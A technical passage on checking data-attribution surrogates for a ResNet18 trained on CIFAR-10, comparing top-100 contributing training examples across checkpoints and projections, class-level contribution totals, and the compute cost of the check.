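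The last comparison is to list, for each test input, the 100 training examples that contribute most to the predicted class under each surrogate and count how many appear in both lists. With 50,000 training examples, two random lists would share 0.2 examples on average. A low overlap is still hard to interpret because Engel and colleagues found contributions spread over thousands of images, so tiny changes can reorder the top of the list. A useful baseline is the overlap between two surrogates of the same checkpoint that use different projection matrices. If the surrogates of the two checkpoints share 40 of the top 100 and the two surrogates of one checkpoint share 45, most of the difference comes from the projection. Comparing the total contribution of each class also helps, because these totals should be much more stable than the order of individual images.

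If training continues on new data, the user can also compare the total contribution of the old examples before and after the extra training. If that total falls while the output stays the same, the refitted surrogate has shifted credit from old examples to new ones. The user should then check whether removing the new examples and retraining from the old checkpoint changes the output, because the fit can shift credit between two groups of similar examples even when neither is necessary.

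For a network the size of Engel and colleagues' ResNet18, the check takes little compute. Computing the projected trace kernel on CIFAR-10 at two checkpoints takes a little over two GPU hours. A second projection at each checkpoint adds another two.
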